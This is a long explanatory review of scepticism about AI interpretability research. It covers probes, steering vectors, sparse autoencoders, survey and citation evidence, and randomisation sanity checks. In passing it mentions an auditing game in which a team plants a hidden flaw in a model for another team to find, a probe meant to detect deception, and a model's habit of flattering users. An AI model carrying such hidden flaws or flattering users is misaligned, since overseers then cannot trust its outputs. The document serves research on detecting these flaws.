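# Is Interpretability Research Useless? The Scepticism of Deep-Learning Practitioners and the Evidence That Would Settle It

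## What is interpretability, and what could it mean to call it useless?

Interpretability research explains a trained model's behaviour in terms people can understand, usually by examining the model's internals. The models are mostly neural networks, the technology behind chatbots, image recognition and programs that play Go. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) distinguish explaining why a system gave a particular output (explainability) from explaining how it works inside (interpretability), but "interpretability" is often used for both. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to identify the computations a network performs, down to its internal parts and their connections. Chris Olah, one of its founders, compares the work to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, where all the machine instructions are available and the task is to recover something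 a programmer could read.

Many people who build neural networks doubt that interpretability research has any practical value. Their doubts differ, so evidence that would persuade one of them may not persuade another.

### Why a network is opaque when every weight is in plain sight

A neural network performs a long series of simple calculations. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies a rule such as "replace anything negative with zero". With inputs 2 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −3, the sum is −2 and the neuron outputs 0. The numbers that the network computes between input and output are its activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many examples to reduce the error, so nobody picks them by hand.

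Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each layer updates the list by adding to its numbers. Components called attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and blocks of neurons process the information at each position separately.

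*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) starts from the fact that people who hold a network's files can inspect every weight and operation in it. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and practitioners understand those lines well. After training, the same network consists of millions of weights, and nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels able to say how it tells a cat from a dog. They think that what people ordinarily call understanding requires a short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play, and a person can hold three rules in mind. Nobody knows a comparably short recipe for judging a position in Go. A list of all the weights in a Go network describes it completely, but on their view the list is too long to provide understanding.

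Hand-written software is easier to understand than generative AI systems because somebody put each function there for a reason. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei repeats a remark by Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built".

An obvious way to start is to examine each neuron and note what it responds to. This sometimes works in image models, where researchers found a neuron that responds to cars and takes input from others that respond to wheels. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Amodei recalls that in language models, the vast majority turned out to be a jumble of words and concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation, usually spread over many neurons, that each correspond to one concept. The common working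 assumption is that a feature is a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed ratio among the neurons' activations. For example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) is strongly present when two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, and weakly present when they have activations of 0.3 and 0.4.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping unrelated ones. Two neurons can represent only two features as directions at right angles, but they can fit a third in between if the network tolerates some interference. Superposition would account for polysemantic neurons, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that it is still a hypothesis for large language models.

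### The main tools

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes out. White-box methods also use its internals. Feature attribution can be either, and the other tools below are white-box.

Feature attribution scores how much each part of an input, such as a pixel or word, contributed to an output. ("Feature" here means a piece of the input, not a direction in activation space.) The scores are easy to find for a model that only adds. If a program rates film reviews by adding 2 for the word "superb" and subtracting 3 for the word "dull", a review with both words gets −1, and the attributions are +2 and −3. In a deep network, the effect of one word depends on the others, so attribution methods approximate. A saliency map shows how sensitive the output is to a small change in each pixel. LIME fits a small additive model to the network's behaviour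 near one input and reports that model's weights. Both methods identify influential inputs but don't show what the network did with them.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to detect whether some information is present in them. Take a layer with two neurons and run four film reviews through it. Suppose two favourable reviews produce the activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two hostile ones produce (1, 2) and (1, 4). A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gets 2 and 4 for the favourable reviews and −1 and −3 for the hostile ones, so a cut at zero separates them. In general a linear probe computes

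ŷ = g(W·h + b),

where h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers fitted to labelled examples, and g converts the result into a prediction. A successful probe establishes that the information is recoverable from the activations. It does not establish that the network uses it. As Barez and colleagues point out, the information may be a leftover from an earlier step that no later layer touches, or the probe may depend on something that merely correlates with the property of interest.

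A steering vector is a direction in activation space that researchers add or subtract while the model runs, to change its behaviour. One popular method subtracts the average activations over examples of an unwanted behaviour from the average over examples of a wanted one. In the toy layer, the averages are (4, 1) for favourable reviews and (1, 3) for hostile ones, which gives the vector v = (3, −2). Researchers then replace h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. At α = 1, the hostile review at (1, 2) moves to (4, 0), which the probe would class as favourable. The real test is the network's own output. If that also changes reliably, the direction has some causal influence on the behaviour and is not just a correlate of it. In its best-known demonstration, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, and the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated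 conversations.

Circuit analysis is the attempt to trace how a network gets from input to output. A circuit is a set of connected network components that together carry out some task. A standard example is the induction circuit, which researchers found in a two-layer transformer. Given the sequence A B C A B, a good guess for the next token is C, because C followed B earlier. One attention head records at each position which token came before it, so the position of C is marked "preceded by B". At the final B, a head in the next layer matches that mark and retrieves C.

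Researchers find and check such parts by intervening. In activation patching they run the model on one input, swap in a component's activations from a run on another input, and let the rest of the computation proceed. The component's score is

s = M(original run) − M(patched run),

where M is some measure of performance, often the margin by which the model prefers the right answer. Ask a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and suppose it prefers "Austin" by a margin of 5. If the margin drops to 1 once a component's activations come from a question about some other city, that component scores 4. Amodei describes a circuit for this very question, in which a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin".

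A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few active features drawn from a large learned dictionary. Its purpose is to untangle polysemantic neurons. An encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list z of feature strengths, most of them zero. A decoder multiplies each strength by the matching dictionary direction and adds up the results to get a copy, ĥ. Training minimises

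‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activations and their copy. The second is a sparsity penalty, λ times the sum of the strengths. Suppose the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activations are (3, 4). Strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two directions give a perfect copy with a penalty of 7λ. A strength of 5 on the third direction alone does the same with a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the single feature. The usual design fixes the length of every direction at 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the copy, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

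However, the penalty also makes a standard SAE understate the strength of features that are clearly present. With λ = 0.1, the total is lowest at a strength of 4.95 instead of 5. Some later variants avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths.

An SAE's features come unlabeled, so researchers, or more often another language model, label each one by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Anthropic used SAEs to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. Researchers dispute how much such features add to what simpler tools provide. Newer methods train a language model to take in activations directly, without a dictionary of features, and answer questions about them in plain words.

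In arguments about all of these tools, faithfulness means how closely an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. A baseline is the simplest competing method that researchers compare a new one against. For language models, the usual baselines are prompting (instructing the model in words) and fine-tuning (training it a little further).

### What people want from an explanation

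Even if one of these tools works exactly as its inventors describe, its usefulness depends on what people want it for. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed the literature of the time and found papers that called models interpretable without defining the word and pursued aims that had little in common. Lipton did find one common reason for wanting interpretations, which is that the standard score for a model, its accuracy on held-out test data, leaves out something people care about. For example, a hiring algorithm should be ethical and lawful as well as good at spotting productive staff, but ethics and legality are hard to write into a training objective.

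The score can leave out several things people want to know. They often mention trust, but the word is ambiguous. If trust means confidence that a model is accurate, accuracy figures are enough and interpretation is unnecessary. If it means being comfortable with handing over control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Scientists may want causal hypotheses from a model that learned only associations. Other people want to know whether a model will still work when conditions change. Lipton gives the example of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The data did show that pattern, because asthmatic patients received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, it would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered these patients' risk.

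A doctor may only want information, such as similar past cases, which a system can provide without revealing how it works. Someone whose life is affected by an algorithm's decision may want reasons specific enough to contest.

Lipton also distinguishes two kinds of interpretation. Transparency concerns how a model works: whether a person could step through the whole calculation, whether each part has an intuitive meaning, and whether the training procedure comes with guarantees. Post-hoc explanation covers whatever else one can extract from a trained model, such as a verbal justification or a saliency map. A model can offer post-hoc explanations without being transparent, just as people readily explain their decisions but cannot see how their own brains work. Lipton warns that post-hoc explanations tuned to satisfy an audience can be plausible but misleading.

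Lipton advises that any claim about interpretability should specify a definition, and that papers on post-hoc methods should also state an objective and show that the method meets it. Critics should meet the same standard, because the claim that interpretability is useless can't be checked until they specify what they mean by interpretability and what it is useless for.

Whether an explanation is useful also depends on who will use it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) sets out who might act on an explanation and what each would need. Developers can use an analysis of individual training examples, or a way to remove a behaviour. Engineers who deploy a model need to know why it fails in their application, while auditors and policymakers need summaries of the whole system. A radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant signs,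 and gets little from a report that layers 7 and 9 interact.

### Six claims

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) sorts the objections that interpretability researchers face and recommends assessing each claim separately instead of dismissing the whole field. Some of the claims below are based on his list. The others come from concerns that Orgad et al. and Barez et al. discuss about faithfulness, users and alternatives that need fewer resources.

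1. The explanations are false: what interpretability methods report about a network does not match the computation that produced its output.
2. Large networks cannot be understood: no account of a large network can be both short enough for a person to grasp and accurate enough to capture what the network does.
3. Explanations do not help users: people who rely on a model's output decide no better with an explanation than without one.
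4. Interpretability does not yield better models or new knowledge: its findings have not enabled anyone to improve a model or to learn something new about the world.
5. Simpler methods do as well: whatever an interpretability method achieves, a baseline such as prompting or fine-tuning achieves at least as well for no more effort.
6. Safety does not benefit: interpretability does not lower the chance that AI systems cause serious harm.

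The claim about understanding concerns what is possible, so it applies to the future as well as the present. The other claims describe the current state of the art and could be true one year and false the next. The safety claim is also hard to test because some of the systems that worry people most do not exist yet. Researchers therefore use proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal nobody can yet test directly. One example is the auditing game, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is.

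### Why one claim does not settle another

The six claims tend to travel together in conversation, but none of them implies any other. Imagine a circuit analysis that correctly identifies every component behind a model's habit of flattering its users. If a few hundred examples of fine-tuning remove the habit sooner and more cheaply, the analysis is faithful and, for that purpose, redundant. Now imagine a probe that its makers describe as a detector of deception, when in fact it responds to some correlate of deception. The description is wrong, and yet the probe may still make a good alarm, since an alarm only has to go off at the right times. (It may also fail as soon as the correlation breaks, which is a reason to care about faithfulness even in an alarm.)

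Much the same is true of understanding. Someone can accept that no person will ever grasp a large network as a whole and still think that an explanation of one particular behaviour is true and worth having. A complete and correct account, meanwhile, might be too long for any clinician to have time to read. Orgad and colleagues call understandability "orthogonal to faithfulness" because an explanation can reflect a model accurately and still be of no use to the person who receives it.

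Interpretability research can provide one of these benefits without the others. A finding may give developers an idea for a better design without helping users understand the model. Better models are also not necessarily safer. Some writers whom Orgad and colleagues cite see performance gains from interpretability as a dual-use problem, since those gains may speed up the development of systems that safety researchers worry about. And an audit that prevents the release of a dangerous model would improve safety without improving any model.

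The claim about simpler methods is the easiest to confuse with the others because it uses a different comparison. The claims about users, better models and safety compare interpretability with doing nothing, while this one compares it with the best simpler alternative. If a white-box method catches 80 faults out of 100 and a well-written prompt catches 85, the white-box method is far better than nothing, but there is still no reason to use it on its own. Orgad and colleagues apply this stricter test to methods that change a model's output, counting only the advantage over methods that need no deep knowledge of the mechanism. If interpretability brought no benefit of any kind to anyone, the claim about simpler methods would also be true, because doing nothing would be a simpler method that works just as well. Short of that extreme, establishing or refuting one of the six claims does not settle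 the other five.

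## Who holds that interpretability is useless, and how common is the view?

Much of the testimony about this scepticism comes from the researchers whose work it targets. Potts, who works on language models at Stanford University, wrote his August 2025 essay for a meeting of interpretability researchers held by Anthropic and the start-up Goodfire. He says that "all of us in the field" are accustomed to responses that range "from skepticism to dismissal". The essay is good evidence that he and the people around him often meet such reactions, but it is poor evidence of how many practitioners share them, because he does not name any sceptics or estimate how many there are.

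He describes six sceptical positions. Some sceptics hold that interpretability cannot succeed in any meaningful sense, either because the best models will always be opaque or because faithful explanations of a complex system are too complex to use. Others think analysis is overrated, because AI is engineering, engineers go by results, and trying things takes less effort than working out a theory. Some define interpretability as analysis only, so no improvement to a model can count as interpretability. The other three positions are that interpretability has not improved models, that any improvements it does bring will lose out to simple systems at larger scale (the Bitter Lesson), and that it has not made AI safer.

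Potts answers all of these, with varying confidence. Against the claim of impossibility, he argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to study than living things, which biologists have not given up on. That is a good reason to try, but full access to a system does not guarantee a description short enough to be useful, as Lillicrap and Kording's example of the Go network illustrates. Potts is more accommodating towards people who would rather wait for theory. He thinks it may be reasonable not to over-invest, though they should hope that somebody else is doing the theoretical work. On safety, he largely agrees with the sceptics and admits that he has no success story.

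Several of these positions are much weaker than the claim that interpretability is useless. Someone who thinks theory can wait, for example, may still expect a lot from interpretability in ten years. Nobody on Potts's list says the explanations are false, a criticism that comes mostly from researchers who study explanations.

### The 2017 debate

In December 2017 the two sides debated in public at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. The conference held a symposium on the subject, and in the announcement, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the organisers wrote of an "explosion of interest". Rich Caruana and Patrice Simard, both of Microsoft, argued for the motion that interpretability is necessary for machine learning, and Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, argued against it.

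LeCun argued mainly from a choice between a perfectly interpretable model that is right 90% of the time and a black box that is right 99% of the time. According to *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (Barry and Charpentier, 2022), he claimed that people always pick the black box, and concluded that they "don't really care about interpretability" and only want reassurance that the model works, which testing can provide.

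The argument depends on where the 99% comes from. Earlier that year, Caruana (2017) had warned in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that models nobody understands can be dangerous in medicine however accurate they are. His stock example was the pneumonia model that Lipton also discusses, which rated asthmatic patients as low-risk because hospitals had treated them so intensively. The researchers had trained several kinds of model on the same hospital records, and they noticed the fault because one model was a set of readable rules that included the one about asthma. Caruana and colleagues, quoted in the magazine Nautilus, inferred that the neural networks must have learned the same thing.

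A higher test score would not have revealed the fault, because the test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same intensive care, so the network's predictions about asthmatics counted as correct. LeCun granted in the debate that testing has to be careful, and a careful tester could have found the fault without looking inside the network, by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without. But the tester would have had to suspect asthma first, which was unnecessary with the readable rules.

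LeCun was arguing that interpretability is not necessary, which is a much weaker claim than that it is useless. He took a similar position that month after the researcher Ali Rahimi used an award lecture at the conference to compare machine learning with alchemy, because so many of its methods work for reasons nobody understands. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong. He also wrote that understanding is "a good thing", and that in the history of technology working inventions have almost always come before the theory. These two episodes suggest that LeCun, the most famous of the sceptics, valued understanding but was unwilling to wait for it before using methods that worked.

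Another paper from the symposium, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017), criticized both camps. Its title comes from the common argument that doctors will reject a diagnosis without an explanation. Few of the researchers who used this argument had asked any doctors what they wanted. Lipton also thought that critics were blaming neural networks for faults that simple models share, since linear models cannot distinguish causes from coincidences either. Detractors of interpretability often argued that people cannot explain their decisions and we trust them anyway. Lipton replied that every speaker at the symposium could explain why they had submitted a paper and come to California, and that people who deny the value of human explanations constantly ask for them.

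Five years later, Shen (2022) wrote as a sceptic who felt outnumbered. *Trust in AI* argues that people can trust a model without knowing how it works, provided they can run it as often as they like and observe what it does. Doctors already trust electrocardiogram machines on that basis. Yet Shen describes the opposite belief as "incredibly widespread" and quotes the US standards institute NIST, Google's advice to developers and an editorial in a Nature journal, all of which treat interpretability as essential to trust. Shen's account and Potts's can both be true, because Shen was quoting public guidance and published papers, while Potts was describing how colleagues respond to his work.

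### Careers, reviewers and the journal Distill

Some researchers may neglect interpretability for reasons unrelated to its merits. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) is Evan Hubinger's summary of his conversations with Olah, and Hubinger warns that it reflects his own interpretation. On this account, universities hired and promoted machine-learning researchers for their conference papers, and reviewers judged those papers by whether they set a benchmark record or, more rarely, proved a theorem. Olah's team had found that image networks detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combine the results. A young researcher could not build a career on such a finding, because it neither sets a record nor proves a theorem.

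Olah's remedy was Distill, an online journal he co-founded and thought of as an "adapter" between the new kind of research and the old way of rewarding it. Distill published visualisations and explanations of existing work as papers in their own right, with interactive diagrams. It kept the formal features of an academic journal so that other researchers would cite its articles and take them seriously.

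In July 2021 the editors suspended publication for a year and left open whether they would resume. They were volunteers, several of them had burned out, and they had come to doubt that publishing in a journal was better for authors than publishing on their own websites. The pause lasted longer than a year. Anthropic's interpretability team, which Olah went on to lead, publishes its papers on its own website.

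The closure is weak evidence for or against the incentive account, since the editors complained of workload, not of hostile hiring committees. Natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, provides better evidence. Its two main conferences, ACL and EMNLP, have had a dedicated track for interpretability and analysis since 2020. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) counted 90 papers in that track in 2020 and 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track they compared. By then, NLP researchers could evidently publish interpretability work at their field's main conferences. Hubinger's account may have been accurate in 2019 and since become outdated.

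Lipton's complaint about incentives in the 2017 paper was nearly the opposite of Olah's. Lipton argued that conferences published new algorithms whose inventors called them interpretable, but seldom published position papers, the natural place to ask whether such claims mean anything. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt describe the same pressure across machine learning. Reviewers reward technical novelty, so authors add complexity and present guesses as explanations. If Lipton and Steinhardt are right, the incentives favoured new methods over careful checking, and so worked against both sceptics and the patient analysis that Olah wanted.

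### What surveys and citations show

Mosbach and colleagues also made the largest attempt so far to measure attitudes. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, made up of every ACL and EMNLP paper from 2018 to 2023 and every paper that cited them or that they cited. Most of these had no field label, so the team trained a classifier to assign one. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from the 2023 conferences had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen machine-translation paper. Only papers on ethics and on large language models did better than interpretability papers by this measure that year. Most citations of interpretability papers came from outside interpretability.

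A paper can cite another only in passing, so Mosbach and colleagues checked whether the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability had relied heavily on an interpretability paper. According to ratings from the search engine Semantic Scholar, 22 of them had. The researchers concluded that the most influential work in NLP acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them.

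In a survey of 138 people between March and June 2024, 133 called interpretability research important. Of the respondents, 61% did not work on interpretability, so at least 79 of those roughly 84 people considered it important. Most respondents thought NLP would have progressed more slowly without it, though few thought progress would have been impossible. Only nine said it had no effect on their own work.

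Respondents were less positive about interpretability when asked about building models. In the survey, 31% said it was not important for engineering large language models, the worst result among the five areas covered, while 72% called it very important for research on bias. Respondents who saw no use for interpretability in their own work often said that a good model needed only scale and performance, and that interpretability helps people understand models but not build them. This is recognisably the view Potts describes.

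These figures are less reassuring for the field than they look. Mosbach and colleagues counted any paper that aims to deepen understanding of how language systems behave or work inside as interpretability research. A respondent who valued a set of test sentences for detecting stereotypes would therefore have counted as valuing interpretability, even without caring about circuits or SAEs. One respondent also complained that the questions covered only whether the work was useful, not whether it was the best use of limited time, which many sceptics dispute.

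The sample also probably leans towards the field. Respondents volunteered after seeing the survey on mailing lists, on social media or in the researchers' own networks, and people who dismiss a subject seldom fill in surveys about it. Potts is among the participants thanked in the paper. PhD students made up 41.3% of the sample, which included five full professors and only one person from industry who was not a researcher. Even a random sample of 138 would leave the 31% uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. Given the probable bias, the true share of NLP researchers who see no value in interpretability for engineering language models may well be higher.

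Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), a smaller study from before the chatbot boom. Most were data scientists or machine-learning engineers in fields such as banking and healthcare. A data scientist who built models for intensive-care units did not believe that "we can get away with providing a black-box model", because the staff would never use it. If that is right, LeCun was wrong to think that people always choose accuracy. Most interviewees wanted better tools for understanding how neural networks reach their predictions. They were uneasy about the tools they had, chiefly attribution methods like LIME, which one called "highly volatile" because its results varied widely between runs.

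However, Hong and colleagues recruited people with experience of interpretability problems or of explaining models to others, then asked them to suggest further contacts. Engineers who never think about interpretability were unlikely to be included. The interviews are good evidence that some practitioners want explanations and distrust the available methods, but they can't be used to estimate how many do.

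A third collection shows how the opinions of well-known researchers spread out. For *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), the editors asked invited contributors whether deep learning will ever be interpretable and whether it needs to be. Six of them answered:

- Melanie Mitchell called interpretability one of the most important challenges in deep learning.
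- Kyunghyun Cho thought it an extremely useful extra that may not be necessary. Doctors prescribe many drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, because controlled trials have shown that they work, though knowing the mechanism would help predict which other patients they suit.
- Preetum Nakkiran doubted that anyone will ever write out by hand a program that performs nearly as well as the best models, but valued current work as a first step towards a theory.
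- Alex Smola was content with simple approximations as long as nobody mistakes them for the truth.
- Andrew Gordon Wilson denied that deep learning is especially hard to interpret in the first place.
- Lipton was the harshest, and thought that companies often use interpretability methods to placate customers.

None of the six called the research useless. Six invited opinions cannot be used to estimate a percentage, but they show that even people who know the subject well differ widely in how strongly they doubt interpretability.

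"Stigma" is a stronger word than "scepticism". It implies that people are penalised for working on interpretability, for example through rejected papers, refused grants or jobs that go to someone else. None of these studies compared interpretability researchers with similar researchers in other fields, which would be necessary to establish such a penalty. The growth from 90 to 160 papers is evidence against outright exclusion, but the acceptance rate can't be calculated without the number of submissions. Lipton's answer in the Goldblum collection suggests the opposite problem, that interpretability papers get too little hostile reviewing. Reviewers at large conferences bid for the papers they want to review, and Lipton thinks that sceptics avoid interpretability papers, which leaves sympathetic reviewers to approve one another's work.

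There seems to be no comparable survey from 2025 or 2026. Engineers who train large models at companies, whom the charge of uselessness most concerns, are almost absent from the evidence. It is fair to say that many NLP researchers doubt interpretability's value for building language models, but nobody has measured whether most deep-learning practitioners think it is useless.

### Who the critics are

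The word "sceptic" also covers people who want quite different things. The practitioners Potts has in mind mostly train models without reading interpretability research or arguing against it. They may also rarely come across it, because, as Mosbach and colleagues note, much mechanistic work appears on company blogs and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, outside the conferences where most NLP research appears. Their indifference shows that they have managed without interpretability so far, but it is weak evidence about the quality of findings they have not looked at.

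Critics inside AI safety have usually read the work closely, and they worry that it takes talent away from better ways of preventing harm. In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published a long LessWrong post, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which examined the ways the research might make AI safer and found nearly all of them inadequate. Readers gave it 336 points, more than any other post that links to Hubinger's write-up of Olah's views, though points reward a post for being worth reading and do not measure agreement. Similar doubts predate the post. According to Hubinger's earlier write-up, Olah saw his belief that very strong interpretability is possible at all as one of the main differences between him and many others in AI safety.

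The most detailed criticism comes from interpretability researchers themselves. The 2017 NIPS workshop *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* was subtitled "Now what?", and its organisers conceded that the practical usefulness of their methods "still needs to be demonstrated". In the Goldblum collection, Lipton reports that tests of explanations with people in realistic settings had overwhelmingly negative results. Leading teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed their approach in 2025 and 2026.

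The survey also found that respondents who worked on interpretability, or who read a lot of it, gave it less credit for progress in NLP than the others did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these insiders may know the field better, or that outsiders may read only the few famous papers while insiders also read the average ones. The people more familiar with the research were less enthusiastic about it, so ignorance cannot explain all of the scepticism. But the insiders were still working in the field, and most of them presumably thought it could do better.

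### The comparison with neural networks

Potts also argues against dismissing interpretability by noting that people once mocked neural networks as a dead end, and now the whole field depends on them. He adds that theoretical physics seemed irrelevant until the atomic bomb, number theory until modern encryption, and information theory until digital communication.

Neural networks did once face scepticism. Geoffrey Hinton, who started working on them in the 1970s, recalls in WNYC Studios' *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* that people then saw neural networks and AI as opposing camps. Wilson writes in the Goldblum collection of "a lot of stigma around deep learning" that lasted until the networks produced striking results on a well-known benchmark.

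However, the list contains only fields that succeeded, and this survivorship bias makes it a poor guide to interpretability's prospects. Potts could have found the same four examples whether four in five dismissed fields turned out well or only four in five hundred did. To estimate the odds, one would have to list fields that people dismissed at some past date, chosen without regard to what happened later, and count the successes. Failed fields are easy to leave off such a list because few people remember them. Potts concludes only that experts' contempt is a poor reason to abandon a line of research, and a few clear counterexamples are enough to support that.

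Opinion about neural networks changed after one won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs identify objects in photographs, by a clear margin. Researchers who disliked neural networks had already accepted the test, so they had to accept the result. Interpretability has had no comparable result, and one will be harder to produce because people often want explanations for things that a test score leaves out. The nearest equivalent in Hubinger's write-up is an early version of the auditing game, in which a researcher must find a planted flaw using only interpretability tools, without seeing the network's mistakes. The flaw might make an image network label any picture with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A sceptic would accept the result as readily as the critics of neural networks accepted ImageNet only if another researcher attempted the same task with the mistakes in view and no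 interpretability tools.

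## Do the explanations describe the network at all?

The first of the six claims is that interpretability methods give explanations that do not match how the network produced its output. Finding an explanation sensible is a poor test of this, because false explanations can be sensible too. A better test is to apply the method to a network for which researchers already know the answer, and the easiest one to make is an untrained network.

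### The randomisation control

A probe can score well on a network's activations even when little of its accuracy comes from what the network learned. Suppose a probe uses a network's activations to classify film reviews as favourable or hostile and gets 85% right. Half the reviews are favourable, so guessing would get 50%. A researcher then builds a second network with the same architecture but random weights, runs the same reviews through it and trains a new probe on its activations. This probe gets 80% right. The second network was never trained, so the researcher can credit at most 5 of the first probe's 35 percentage points above guessing to what the original network learned.

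A random network can do this well because random weights scramble the words of a review without erasing them. The activations for a review containing "superb" still differ from those for a review containing "dull", so a probe trained on labelled reviews can learn which pattern goes with which verdict.

The remaining 5 points could be luck, since random networks differ from one another. The researcher therefore repeats the comparison with B random networks and computes

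p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 random networks reaches 85%, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. If three of them reach it, p is 4/21, or about 0.19, and the result is unimpressive.

Passing this control does not make an explanation true. The average of a network's weights, for example, would differ between trained and random networks but explain nothing. An explanation that fails is not necessarily false, since the information about sentiment is present in both networks. But we can't infer from it what the network learned, which is usually what people want to know.

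### Saliency maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied the control to several kinds of saliency map. They took trained networks, including one that classifies everyday photographs, and replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting from the output. The simplest kind, the plain gradient map, changed as more layers were randomised. So did GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed, and neither did its combination with GradCAM.

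In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, because the shuffled labels have no relation to what the images show. Some methods still produced maps for it that an analyst could have mistaken for genuine ones. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a network trained on CT scans. If an explanation stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't have explained how the scans relate to the correct ones.

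They also found out why people had trusted the maps. An edge detector, which needs neither a network nor training data, produced very similar pictures. When a network labels a photograph "bird" and the map outlines a bird, the viewer assumes the outline shows why the network chose that label. Visual inspection misled people even about methods that did respond to the weights. With integrated gradients, another popular method, the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the map's division of pixels into those for and against the label was no longer related to the original division.

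A 2021 reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reports that the outcome depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. A photograph with a single object is a weak test of whether a method depends on the network, because there is only one thing to outline. Guided Backpropagation therefore does depend on the network in some settings, but anyone using it on ordinary photographs needs to check first whether theirs is one of them.

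### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

SAEs went through a broad version of the same test seven years later. Researchers usually judge an SAE partly by how well the labels fit its features. They give a language model a feature's label and a set of texts with some words marked, and ask it whether the right words are marked. If the model can tell, the feature counts as interpretable.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on versions of the same models with random weights. For comparison, they also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that no word had a consistent representation. Labels for the noise version were hardly better than chance. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped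 in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models.

This is probably because text is itself sparse. Most words are absent from most sentences, and a random network preserves that pattern, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on one particular word. That feature's label is easy to write and correct, but it describes the text more than the network.

Heap and colleagues then counted how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In random models, they still responded to only one or a few. SAEs had therefore found something in trained networks that they had not found in random ones, and the standard score did not reflect this difference. The finding is evidence against the score, and for this reason Heap and colleagues explicitly decline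 to conclude that SAEs fail.

It is also possible to randomise the SAE and leave the network alone. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In one version they froze the dictionary at random directions and trained only the rest of the SAE. In another they froze the encoder, which decides when each feature is active. A third let the dictionary directions move, but only within a fixed distance of their random starting points. These handicapped SAEs came close to fully trained ones on every standard test:

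| Test | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Fit of the labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Single features as probes for known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Precise edits to the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The version with limited movement can still learn a good deal. It required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees. That is enough for a direction that began at right angles to a real feature to reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. The comparison establishes that four widely used tests can barely distinguish the dictionaries of ordinary SAEs from dictionaries with most of the learning removed, but it does not establish that the ordinary dictionaries are worthless.

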